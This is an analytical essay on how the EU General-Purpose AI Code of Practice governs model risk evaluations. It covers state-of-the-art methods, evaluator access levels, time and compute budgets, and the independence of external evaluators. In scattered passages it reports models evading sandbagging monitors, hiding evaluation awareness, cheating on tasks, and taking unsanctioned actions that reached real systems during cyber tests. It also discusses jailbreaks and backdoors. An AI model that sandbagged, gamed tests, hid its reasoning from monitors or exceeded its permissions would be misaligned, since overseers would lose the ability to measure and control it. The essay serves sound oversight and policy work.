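Suppose a provider plans to release a model in March and has tested the model's hacking ability with last year's method. The model solved 12 of 40 tasks, or 30%, and the provider's next risk tier begins at 45%. In January, a research group publishes a stronger way to run agents in such tests.

The provider first has to find out how much more the new method would reveal and what it would cost. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock et al., 2026) offers a framework for this kind of comparison. Staff of the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre co-wrote the paper in a personal capacity.

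The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) summarises the framework as three steps. The first, suitability, is to check whether an evaluation provides enough information about a specific risk. The second, necessity, is to check whether another evaluation would provide comparable information with less intrusion or fewer resources. The third, balancing, is to weigh the value of the information against the burden of getting it.

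Under this framework, the necessity step compares only evaluations of similar informational value, so the provider can't reject the new method at that step just because last year's method is cheaper. If the new method reveals much more, the provider weighs its cost only in the balancing step.

The simplest comparison is to run both methods on the same model and the same 40 tasks. Suppose the model solves eight tasks only with the new method and one only with the old method. Its score rises to 19 out of 40, or 47.5%. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, assuming the tasks are independent. The new score also puts the model in the higher tier, so the provider could hardly defend relying on the old result.

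UK AISI reports that INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, recommends deciding early which results would change the next step. This advice is useful here because a method whose results might change the model's tier deserves more effort than one that adds detail to a settled result.

The answer is less clear if the two methods score about the same. Suppose the new method solves four tasks that the old one misses, and misses three that the old one solves. The score rises by one task, to 32.5%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true gain extends to about 15 percentage points. The provider would need more tasks, or a wider safety margin, before it could treat the methods as equivalent.

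If a larger comparison confirmed the tie, the provider would have a good case for keeping the cheaper method, because signatories recognise in recital (f) that a more efficient way to achieve equal or better safety counts as advancing the state of the art.

The Code sets no cut-off date for new methods, but its example of 20 business days for an evaluation gives a rough idea of what is practical. A provider that learns of a method two months before release usually has time to use it, but two days is too short. In that case, the provider can probably release the model with the older test, but it should then immediately consider whether its Model Report needs an update.

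### What the provider must record

Under Measure 10.1, signatories keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment. If they rely on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or more innovative method to show adherence to the Code, they also keep a justification for choosing it. They must be able to give this information to the AI Office on request.

In the example, a good record would include the date of the provider's search for methods, the main candidates, both methods' costs and task-by-task results, the reason for the final choice, and what would lead the provider to change it. Citing one paper that used last year's method would show only that someone had previously found that method acceptable.

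The wording covers the method a provider chose but does not explicitly require reasons for rejecting others. A provider that never looked for a stronger method might therefore have no record of the alternatives. But it can hardly justify calling its method state of the art without comparing it with them, so the AI Office could reasonably treat a missing comparison as a missing justification.

Signatories may also leave this information scattered and compile it only when the AI Office asks. That saves paperwork but makes it easier to invent a reason afterwards, so dated notes from the time of the decision are much stronger evidence. It is unclear how long signatories must keep the justifications, because the ten-year retention rule comes earlier in the measure, directly after the list of technical descriptions, and may not cover justifications.

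### When a new method forces an update

Now suppose the research group publishes in April, a month after release. The Code lists better evaluation methods among its examples of reasons to update a Model Report under Measure 7.6. These examples illustrate a general condition, that the safety case has been materially undermined, so a new method probably triggers an update only if it casts doubt on that case, though the Code could also be read as requiring an update after any material improvement in methods.

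The same publication can then have different consequences for different models. If the new method typically adds about 15 points, a model that scored 5% would reach about 20%, far below the 45% tier. A model that scored 30% would reach that tier, and its provider should begin a new assessment. To tell which case applies, the provider has to estimate the likely gain, perhaps by running the new method on a sample of its tasks.

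The regular six-monthly update protects less than it seems to. Signatories may reuse whatever is "still appropriate", and under the glossary best practice can count as appropriate. A provider could therefore argue that it may reuse last year's test because the test was state of the art when it was run and has since become best practice. The wording gives this argument some support, but accepting it would let an evaluation fall behind the standard that Measure 3.2 sets for new ones. Under a purposive reading, the argument should fail whenever the newer method could change the conclusion.

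Under Measure 1.3, signatories also assess their Safety and Security Framework at least every 12 months after release and update it as appropriate to keep it state of the art. The Framework describes the provider's processes only at a high level, so this assessment may miss individual tests that are outdated, even if it catches an outdated approach to testing.

### Who decides what the forefront is

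The provider decides first, because it chooses the method and writes the justification. It should know the field reasonably well, since it must use information that is not specific to the model when designing its evaluations. The Code suggests ways to gather that information, such as literature reviews and expert interviews.

When signatories draw up their list of risks, they must take into account relevant information from the AI Office, the Scientific Panel of independent experts and initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the international network of AI institutes. Measure 3.2 gives these bodies no similar role in choosing evaluation methods. An external evaluator can show that a stronger method works by using it, but the signatory does not have to adopt that method.

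The AI Office has the strongest claim to settle a dispute, at least in the first instance, because signatories agree in recital (i) to interpret the chapter in accordance with any guidance the Office issues on the AI Act. The Office could therefore explain which methods it considers adequate for a given risk without waiting for a revision of the Code. The chairs wanted it to provide such guidance continuously as the field developed.

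The Code defines best practice by what providers accept. The international network's best-practice document does not show this, because government institutes wrote it to support third-party evaluators. It also does not settle which methods are at the forefront. For instance, NAAIMES leaves open whether versions of an evaluation that use less computing power count as good practice. A provider that follows the document has evidence of careful work, but would still have to check whether better methods exist.

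### Standards and guidance by late 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the European standards bodies nor the AI Office appears to have published a standard or formal guidance on evaluating models with systemic risk.

The standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing for the AI Act concern high-risk AI systems, a separate category, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The work is late, as the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting* notes. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. After publication, the European Commission must still review the standards before deciding whether to list them in the EU's Official Journal. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards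 too, but only as far as these cover the chapter's provisions.

The Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibility for risk within a company. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence of outside testers. A similar checklist for Appendix 3 would help providers and the AI Office, even if it named no single best method.

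The AI Office also tells signatories its views in meetings. At the fourth meeting of their taskforce, in July 2026, it presented ways of using data on real-world use to support risk assessment, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). It also insisted that providers use "marginal-risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances. These clauses cover cases where a provider might proceed because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. Such meetings can clarify expectations quickly, but companies outside the taskforce get less guidance.

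The AI Office's safety unit has also written a blog post for the AAIMES Network's series on evaluation practice. The post can show how the unit's staff think, but it is a weak basis for finding a provider in breach.

### Whether a moving standard works

Regulators of fast-changing technologies face a dilemma, according to a policy brief on the Code by the think tank interface. Very specific rules become obsolete, while vague ones leave companies unsure what compliance requires. The AI Act used broad terms such as "state of the art" to avoid becoming obsolete, and the Code was supposed to reduce the resulting uncertainty. But the Code also uses "state of the art" for evaluation methods, so much of the uncertainty remains.

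There is a good case for a moving standard in this field. If the drafters had fixed a token budget for cyber tests in July 2025, UK AISI's results with larger budgets could have made the rule look badly outdated within a year, and the two-yearly review would have been too slow to correct it. The chairs wanted the Commission to be able to make emergency updates with immediate effect, but only in very rare cases.

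The duty to use state-of-the-art methods reduces legal certainty, because a method that looked reasonable when a provider chose it may look careless a year later, once a better one is widely known. The fair test is what a competent team could have found and used at the time, which is another reason to date the record. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis of the draft, suggests that regulators can add procedural instruments where the substance of a rule is uncertain. The duty to justify choices under Measure 10.1 works this way. It gives a provider a way to show that it chose carefully, although it does not specify which method is right.

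Private methods are harder to deal with because the definition of the state of the art is not limited to published work. If one company's secret technique set the standard for all, its competitors would have duties they could not know about. It makes more sense for published methods to set the minimum for everyone, and for a provider with a better method to use it on its own models. Even so, a large developer may have an advantage, because it can claim that its private method goes beyond the state of the art when few outsiders can check.

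The standard may also discourage providers from publishing stronger tests, because doing so raises the minimum for them and their competitors and may trigger updates to reports on models already on the market. In the recitals, signatories recognise the advantages of sharing evaluation methods, but the Code doesn't require them to publish their methods.

The standard is hardest to apply where the field has no agreed best method, as with manipulation and many tests of what a model is inclined to do. If one respectable test of manipulation puts a model in a low tier and another puts it in a high one, the provider can't use "state of the art" to decide which result to believe. The provider should report both results and explain the difference. If it can't explain the difference, the safety margin should cover the worse result.

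Providers would have to make some choices even in a mature field. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra. A model that solves 30 of 100 tasks and refuses 20 would score 50% under this rule instead of 30%. Counting refusals as successes is more cautious, but the choice depends on whether the provider would rather overestimate a capability or miss one. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the stages where such choices arise, so that providers have to disclose them in a comparable form.

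The AI Office can enforce the duty without deciding exactly where the forefront is. It receives Model Reports from all the signatories with such models, which show it the methods most of them use for a given risk. A provider whose method is clearly weaker than its competitors' has fallen below best practice, and therefore below the state of the art. If all the providers use the same outdated test, the AI Office has to rely on outside research, for example by running a published alternative on a sample of their tasks. It could also publish a list of methods it no longer accepts for particular risks, which would give providers some certainty and leave them free to choose among the better methods.

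## Staff, model access, time and computing power for evaluators

Many of the best evaluation methods work only if testers can fine-tune the model, read its reasoning or run it for hours. Appendix 3.4 therefore regulates what goes into an evaluation. Outsiders have a hard time judging the quality of the result, because a low score can mean either that the model lacks an ability or that the testers missed it. It is much easier to find out who ran the test, what they could access and how long they had.

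The appendix requires qualified evaluators who have access to the model, information about it, time, computing power, and enough staff and engineering support. These rules cover the provider's own teams and, through Appendix 3.5, its external evaluators.

### Who runs the tests

Under the Code, a team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk. Samwald and colleagues list three alternative signs of such expertise or knowledge:

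- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience relevant to the risk;
- having designed or developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field or, if the field is new, equivalent experience from studying it or working in a closely related one.

The team as a whole has to combine subject knowledge with technical skill in working with models. A virologist may not know how to set up an agent, and a machine-learning engineer may not notice that a model's instructions for growing a virus would fail in the laboratory. But the qualifications are weak evidence of how good someone is at getting a model to perform. Few people have spent three years testing AI agents, so providers will probably often rely on the allowance for new fields, for example by hiring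 penetration testers, who break into computer systems to find their weaknesses.

External evaluators must have experience conducting model evaluations, while a provider's own team can qualify through research or work in the field. External evaluators also need information security protocols and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. A university group with expertise in pathogens but no secure way to store its results would not qualify.

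### What each kind of access shows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains what testers can learn from different kinds of access. With ordinary access through an API (an interface for software), testers send prompts and read the replies. They can find dangerous abilities and jailbreaks, but only those that their prompts happen to bring out. The main security risk is distillation, in which someone trains a copy of the model on a large number of its answers.

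Raw output probabilities make measurements more precise. Before choosing each token, a model calculates a score, or logit, for every token it knows and converts these scores into probabilities. If it has a 30% chance of choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question, a tester can read that figure from one query instead of estimating it from many. In Miller's example, where the chances of a right answer are spread evenly across questions, this removes two thirds of the variance in the test score, as much as unlimited repeated attempts would. The probabilities help less when the model reasons before answering, because the final probability then depends on the reasoning in that run.

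The scores also reveal part of the model's design. The last layer calculates them from a list of internal numbers with a fixed linear formula, so the scores for many prompts vary in only as many independent directions as the list has entries. An outsider can count these directions to find the length of the list, which is the network's width. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of this by Carlini and others.

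A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, can show that a model refused a task or held back rather than being unable to do it. METR (2025) found that when a model needed its chain of thought to make use of a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect that use. Some newer models reveal less in their reasoning. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra writes shorter, more compressed reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in adversarial tests it can underperform without being caught by monitors built to detect this. Sharing raw reasoning also creates a security risk, because a rival could use it to train its own model, a process called distillation.

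Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and testers can train classifiers on them to detect things the model does not write down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 had significant awareness of being evaluated, which it did not always put into words. Gradients, which show how small internal changes would alter the output, help testers search for attacks systematically. Access to activations and gradients also makes it easier to reverse-engineer the model and, in the worst case, recover some of its weights.

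A helpful-only version of a model has few or no safeguards, so testers can measure its abilities without refusals interfering. A dishonest evaluator, or a thief with an evaluator's password, could use the same version for a real attack. The model can also take unsanctioned actions without anyone misusing it. In 122 cyber test runs from 25 to 28 July 2026, UK AISI recorded 19 such actions by agents based on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some agents reached real systems, though AISI identified no real-world harm. The risk factors included reduced safeguards, internet access, tools and credentials. By October, AISI had changed the security of its testing environment, but more work remained.

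### The security side

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated these dangers after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project. The table gives some of the ratings.

| Access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Use for real harm | Accidental exposure |
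|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs, raw probabilities and chains of thought | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The high rating for theft in the second row mainly reflects direct copying of the weights. But testers can study activations without holding the weights if the provider runs the analysis on its own servers and returns the results. Other precautions include passwords that expire automatically, background checks and work on the provider's premises. The Code tells signatories to consider security risks when they give testers deeper access.

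Some security measures conflict with good testing. Appendix 4.3 suggests limiting the rate of a model's output to make theft harder, but a low limit can stop an evaluation from finishing. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing evaluators' sessions, while Appendix 3.5 prohibits signatories from storing or analysing external test runs without the evaluators' permission. A contract could settle both points in advance, for instance by setting a high rate limit for named accounts and logging who connected and how much they used, but not what they asked.

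### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues describe access along three dimensions: model access, information and time. Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box access (prompts and replies) and grey-box access (some internals and fine-tuning), to white-box access (full use of the internals). Information covers the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the provider's own evaluations and its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three access levels, each including everything in the one below.

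| Level | Model access | Examples of information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | API, versions from different stages of training, helpful-only versions, chains of thought, filters switched on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal results | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the testers' own data, output probabilities, control over how the model picks tokens | Tool configurations, methods behind the internal results | At least 20 business days |
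| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the testers define | Full internal reports and transcripts, detailed contents of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Their main argument for wider access is that it reduces false negatives, cases where testers miss a dangerous ability. Testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts. If one prompt in ten million triggers a hidden behaviour, 100,000 random prompts have about a 1% chance of finding it. Fine-tuning and methods that act on the model's internals do not depend on guessing the right prompt. Testers can also use information about the training data to decide where to look, and with more time they can fix and repeat failed tests. Wider access can also reduce false positives, because testers can check an alarming result before reporting it.

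The argument is convincing in principle, but much of the evidence for white-box methods comes from open models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluators who had tried full white-box access on a closed model, so the size of the benefit there is uncertain.

The kinds of access can only partly replace each other. Output probabilities save time because testers need fewer samples, but testers who can only send prompts cannot reliably find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off), however much documentation they have. Detailed information is also of little use to testers who have no time to read it.

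The levels need some work. AL1 is described as giving evaluators too little time to rerun tests or design their own, yet it allows at least 20 business days, the same as AL2. Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels but put raw chains of thought and system prompts in AL2 instead of AL1. A company that reports "AL1 access" would therefore have to explain which version it means.

### What counts as appropriate access

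Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what this means in practice, and Hurel and colleagues cite them in making the same complaint. Charnock and colleagues match their three access levels (AL) to the glossary's three ways of being appropriate: AL1 is best practice and the minimum, AL2 is the state of the art, and AL3 goes beyond the state of the art. They based this on what companies had disclosed, and they accept that best practice may not be enough to comply.

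Testers must have adequate access to carry out the evaluations that Appendix 3 requires, which must use state-of-the-art elicitation and minimise the risk of sandbagging. They may need permission to fine-tune the model to meet this standard, since further training was what restored the hidden abilities in the auditing games by Taylor and colleagues. AL1 does not include fine-tuning, so it is probably too low for a new frontier model whose safety case depends on the model being unable to do something.

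Under Appendix 3.4, a provider can leave out a form of model access that the evaluation does not need, because the words "as appropriate" come before the list. Without those words, access to every listed item, such as activations and gradients, would be compulsory, since the glossary says "including" introduces a minimum list. A provider that leaves out an item should be able to explain how the evaluators could reach their conclusion without it.

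AL2 seems achievable. Charnock and colleagues consider it clearly within reach because APIs, secure computing environments and confidentiality agreements can contain most of the risk. Developers have also shared sensitive material with outsiders before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information.

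### Twenty business days

Testers need time to design or adapt an evaluation, debug it, run it and analyse the results. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call this a requirement, which is too strong, but a provider that allows much less time needs a good reason.

Twenty days is generous for rerunning a finished set of automated tests but short for a human uplift study, in which the team may have to recruit participants, train them and watch them work for weeks. New methods also take longer to debug, and the appendix lists novelty among the factors that determine how much time is appropriate.

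The documented periods for external evaluators are much shorter. Charnock and colleagues report that these evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and no more than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found no developer that had given external evaluators more than 20 business days. These cases come from 2025, before the AI Office could enforce the rules.

Evaluators' access to models was patchier in 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many requests, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final configuration before release. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial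 Times report that AISI had received no pre-release access to Mythos 5.1, although similar US organisations had.

Outsiders can rarely check such reports. In January 2026 the UK's AI minister declined, in a written answer to Parliament, to give a running commentary on which models the government was testing (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The GPT-5.5 case shows that a short test can find a serious flaw, that fixes need testing too, and that it matters when testers receive the final version. Models can change a lot in the last month before release, so 20 days with an early version may reveal little about the one customers get. Evaluators could sensibly spend about three weeks building and debugging their tests on an early version and the last week testing the final one.

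Frequent releases make it harder to give evaluators enough time. Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, 12 weeks (about 60 business days) later. A full evaluation period would take up a third of that time. Providers can give testers more time by letting them start during training. They could also schedule some testing independently of launches, as METR did in its February exercise, which covered the internal models the companies had at the time.

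### Computing power and engineering

Computing budgets must allow for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. If a team wants ten attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, and the model generates 5 million tokens per attempt at 100 tokens a second, each attempt takes about 14 hours. Running all 700 attempts one after another would take more than a year, but running 100 at a time would take about four days. At UK AISI's average of about $10 per run, the tokens would cost around $7,000. For a test like this, the limit on parallel runs matters more than the cost of tokens.

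Other tests cost far more, especially with larger budgets, more tasks or expensive tools. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that the "most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. Such a tool could stop too early when a single success matters.

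Outside testers may depend on the provider for computing power. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies have given it access and tokens, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A provider can therefore weaken an outside evaluation by being slow to raise a limit or repair a broken interface. The Code requires adequate engineering support, but it lets signatories rely on external evaluators' assurances that they have enough staff.

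### Good inputs and bad evaluations

Rules about inputs are easy to check. The AI Office could compare contracts, account records and token counts with what the provider claims in its Model Report, without judging the science. The rules also limit what a provider can credibly conclude. For example, if nobody could fine-tune the model, a low score does little to rule out sandbagging.

But a provider can satisfy such rules without giving testers enough usable access. Twenty days of access are much less useful if the interface fails for eight of them, or if the chains of thought arrive on day 18. Better measures are the number of days on which testers had everything they needed, and the number of tokens they used compared with the number they had planned.

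Even experienced evaluators with extensive model access may not get a usable result. METR, one of the most experienced evaluators in the field, had access to the final model of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version, raw chains of thought, a guide to OpenAI's agent software and answers to questions about internal matters. The model cheated so often that METR could not produce a robust estimate of its time horizon. More days or tokens would not necessarily have helped, because the problem was partly that the model could exploit the tasks.

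A supervisor could test a team's skill more directly by giving it a model with a known hidden ability, as Taylor and colleagues did, and checking whether the team can bring that ability out. Failure would be a concern even if the team's members have doctorates. Passing would be good evidence of competence, but only for abilities hidden in a similar way.

METR found the visible misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models show much less misbehaviour, they may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR argues that testers cannot tell which from a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. The information listed in Appendix 3.4 does not include monitoring records or reports of internal incidents, but the list is only a minimum, so testers who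 need such records to judge a risk have a good case for requesting them.

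## Independent external evaluators

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified independent external evaluators evaluate the model, in addition to running their own evaluations. It makes exceptions for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one and for a provider that has searched for suitable evaluators without success.

A company that tests its own product has an incentive not to search thoroughly for problems that would delay the launch. Outside evaluators may also find problems that insiders missed, as UK AISI did when it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) likewise states that outside assessments can confirm safety claims, add independence and fill gaps in expertise. But the Forum is an association of AI developers, and its report describes these assessments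 as something companies do "where appropriate", whereas the Code makes them the default.

### What the evaluators have to do

External evaluations must meet the same standards of validity, reproducibility and elicitation as the provider's own. The requirement for external evaluation applies to each systemic risk separately, so an outside test of a model's hacking ability does not count as a test of whether it can help someone develop biological weapons. One organisation can evaluate several risks if it has the expertise for each.

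The appendix sets no minimum number of evaluators or tests, so a provider could probably comply by having one outside evaluation done for each risk. That evaluation would need to be strong enough to support a conclusion, which a set of fifty multiple-choice questions about biology would not be.

Even a good evaluator may miss important risks if the evaluation is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed assessment schemes can miss the most important causes of harm and protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Evaluations under Appendix 3.5 could have a similar problem if the provider decides on every task in advance. Letting the evaluators design some of the tests would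 reduce this risk.

The provider decides whether the risk is acceptable, and external evaluators cannot veto its decision. However, the provider must explain to the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision.

### What counts as independent

The Code defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control. Contracts and conflict-of-interest policies are supposed to protect this freedom.

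Management dependence is the easiest kind to recognise, for instance when the provider appoints some of the evaluator's directors. Financial dependence is a matter of degree, and the Code sets no threshold for it. The definition rules out only dependence, so an evaluator can presumably charge a fee. A fee that makes up 2% of the evaluator's income is unlikely to make it dependent, while one that makes up 60% almost certainly does. Owning shares in the provider is a problem even without a fee, because a damaging report could reduce their value.

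No one can test a closed model with complete operational independence, since the tester needs the provider's servers, accounts and technical help. The sensible reading of independence is that the provider must not be able to use them to influence the conclusions. For example, a contract could guarantee access for the whole testing period regardless of the early results.

Donations from a provider's employees are a harder case. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that it received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers and had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. The Code's definition mentions the signatory and related companies but not their staff, so it may not cover these donations. But an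 evaluator that gets nearly a third of its income from a company's employees has a reason not to upset them. The AI Office can only take this into account if it knows the figures, which not every evaluator publishes.

### Payment and future access

Companies have strong incentives to game audits and influence how auditors report the results, according to *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations. Selective reporting can make even a technically rigorous evaluation misleading.

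A provider can have such influence without threatening anyone. Suppose an evaluator earns €1 million a year from one provider and thinks a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10% to 40%. Publishing the report would cost the evaluator an expected €300,000 in the next year alone. The evaluator may still publish it, but will feel some pressure to soften the wording.

Refusing payment removes only part of this pressure. METR takes no money for its evaluations, but it needs access to unreleased models, and the companies decide whether to invite it back. Access may matter more than money to a research organisation whose reputation depends on testing the newest models.

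Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum's founding members providing the initial money. This would weaken the link between a company's payment and the result of its own assessment. The companies could still cut their contributions if they disliked evaluators in general, so the fund would need multi-year commitments and managers the companies do not control. Each company would also still control access to its models.

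Appendix 3.5 requires a provider to appoint qualified evaluators but not to reappoint the same ones for later models, so a provider can replace a critical evaluator with a milder one and still comply. The AI Office could ask why if a provider dropped an evaluator straight after a critical report. A contract covering the next three models would be a better safeguard, because the provider would have to choose the evaluator before knowing the results.

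### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A provider doesn't need external evaluators for a given risk if its new model is about as safe as a "safe reference model". The exemption is meant for cases such as a smaller, cheaper version of a model that external evaluators have already tested. It applies to each risk separately, so a model could be exempt for chemical weapons but not for cyber offence.

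The provider must know the reference model well, and the model must either predate the Code or have passed a full risk assessment. In the second case, the AI Office must also have received its Model Report. Under Appendix 2.1, the provider must also have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The Code assumes that a provider has enough information about its own models. It assumes the same about someone else's model only if the provider has everything needed for a full risk assessment, including the model's parameters. A provider will therefore find it very hard to use a competitor's closed model as the reference model.

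Appendix 2.2 then compares the two models on foreseeable harms, known differences and benchmark scores. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error".

Suppose the new model scores 52% on a biology benchmark and the reference model scores 50%, on 200 questions each. If the samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about −8 to +12 points. The provider has not shown that the new model is no more capable, because the result is compatible with an increase of about 12 points. The provider might call the scores equal within the margin of error, since the difference is not statistically significant, but that margin is nearly 10 points on each side, which is not negligible.

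Accepting any difference within the statistical noise would let a provider get its exemption because its test was too small to detect a real difference. With only 50 questions per model, scores of 65% and 50% would qualify, because the uncertainty interval for the 15-point difference would run from −4 to +34 points, which includes zero.

On the other hand, a rule with no tolerance would exempt almost nothing. If two equally capable models are tested on five separate benchmarks, the new one will score no higher than the old one on all five only about 3% of the time. An equivalence test, in which the provider decides beforehand how large an increase counts as negligible, avoids both problems. If the provider chooses 5 points and the observed difference is 2 points, it needs about 2,100 questions per model to keep the upper end of the confidence interval below 5.

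The Code also lets providers disregard a minor increase in capability that does not materially increase the risk, but they must allow for measurement error with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". In the 52% example, the provider should therefore ask whether a model 12 points better than the reference would be materially more dangerous. The exemption could still be justified if even that model would be far too weak to help anyone make a weapon.

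Benchmark scores alone are never enough to qualify a model for the exemption from independent external evaluation. Two models can give the same answers to biology questions while only one can operate laboratory software for hours without help. A known difference like that could rule out the exemption.

Small increases can also add up. If five successive models each score 2 points higher than the one before, the last scores 8 points higher than the first, although each increase looked harmless. It is unclear whether an exempted model can serve as the reference for the next one. Appendix 2.2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests that an exempted model has not completed the full assessment and so can't qualify as a reference on that basis. The AI Office should adopt this reading because it would force providers to keep comparing new models with a fully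 assessed one.

If the reference model loses its status, for instance because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped. During that time, the newer model can stay on the market without an external evaluation, unless the discovery also requires the provider to reassess it.

### When a provider can't find an evaluator

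The second exemption is for providers that fail to appoint a qualified evaluator despite starting their search early and promptly notifying the evaluators they identified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

The call for evaluators and the testing take 20 business days each, or 40 in total, not counting time for contracts and background checks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 about 60 business days after it published the system card for Mythos 5. A provider on that schedule can't wait until a model is nearly finished to start looking for evaluators, so a standing list would be more practical than a new call each time.

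A provider could abuse the exemption by making its own search fail. It could offer only five days of access, demand control over publication or set a fee that covers a fraction of the costs, and then report that no suitable evaluator accepted. Appendix 3.5 requires adequate access, information, time and resources for external evaluators, so a search that does not offer these should not count as genuine. The AI Office could ask to see the terms and the replies, because if three qualified groups declined for the same reason, the terms were probably inadequate.

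A provider that uses this exemption must count the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose external evaluators got scores 4, 6, 9 and 13 points higher than the provider's own team did on its last four models. The new model scores 40% in internal tests, and the next risk tier begins at 50%. The average gain of 8 points would bring it to 48%, but the largest would bring it to 53%. Four cases are too few to rule out another large gain, so the careful choice is to treat the model as in the higher tier.

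Small and medium-sized providers may ask the AI Office for support or resources to meet Appendix 3.5. The largest companies do not have this option, and their size makes it harder for them to claim that no evaluators were available.

### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office has begun to work out who should count as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published in June, invited applications from evaluators of these models and from people with a record of influential work on their governance. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for an online workshop, and experts from 19 of them took part on 15 July.

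At the workshop, the AI Office proposed the requirements for external evaluators as part of its plan for a system that scores them on qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's event report, published on 21 October, evaluators should have expertise in the risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial and operational influence.

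Participants responded positively but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office replied during the workshop and in writing. It describes the written report as its current view, which may change as the field develops.

Qualifications and independence each need their own minimum score, because the Code requires both and a single total could hide a serious weakness in one. For example, an evaluator who gets 9 out of 10 for qualifications and 3 for independence has the same 12 points as one who gets 6 for both, but may be too close to the provider to count as independent. Financial dependence can be scored because it comes in degrees, but scoring fits badly with a definition that allows no dependence.

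Public scores would help providers find evaluators and make it easier to check a provider's claim that it could not find a qualified one. They could also keep new organisations out of the market if most of the points went to organisations with a long track record. Scoring the experience of individual team members could still allow a new organisation with experienced staff to qualify.

The proposed requirements apply to evaluators that providers engage. They don't cover the Scientific Panel or the independent experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations.

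### AEF-1 and its critics

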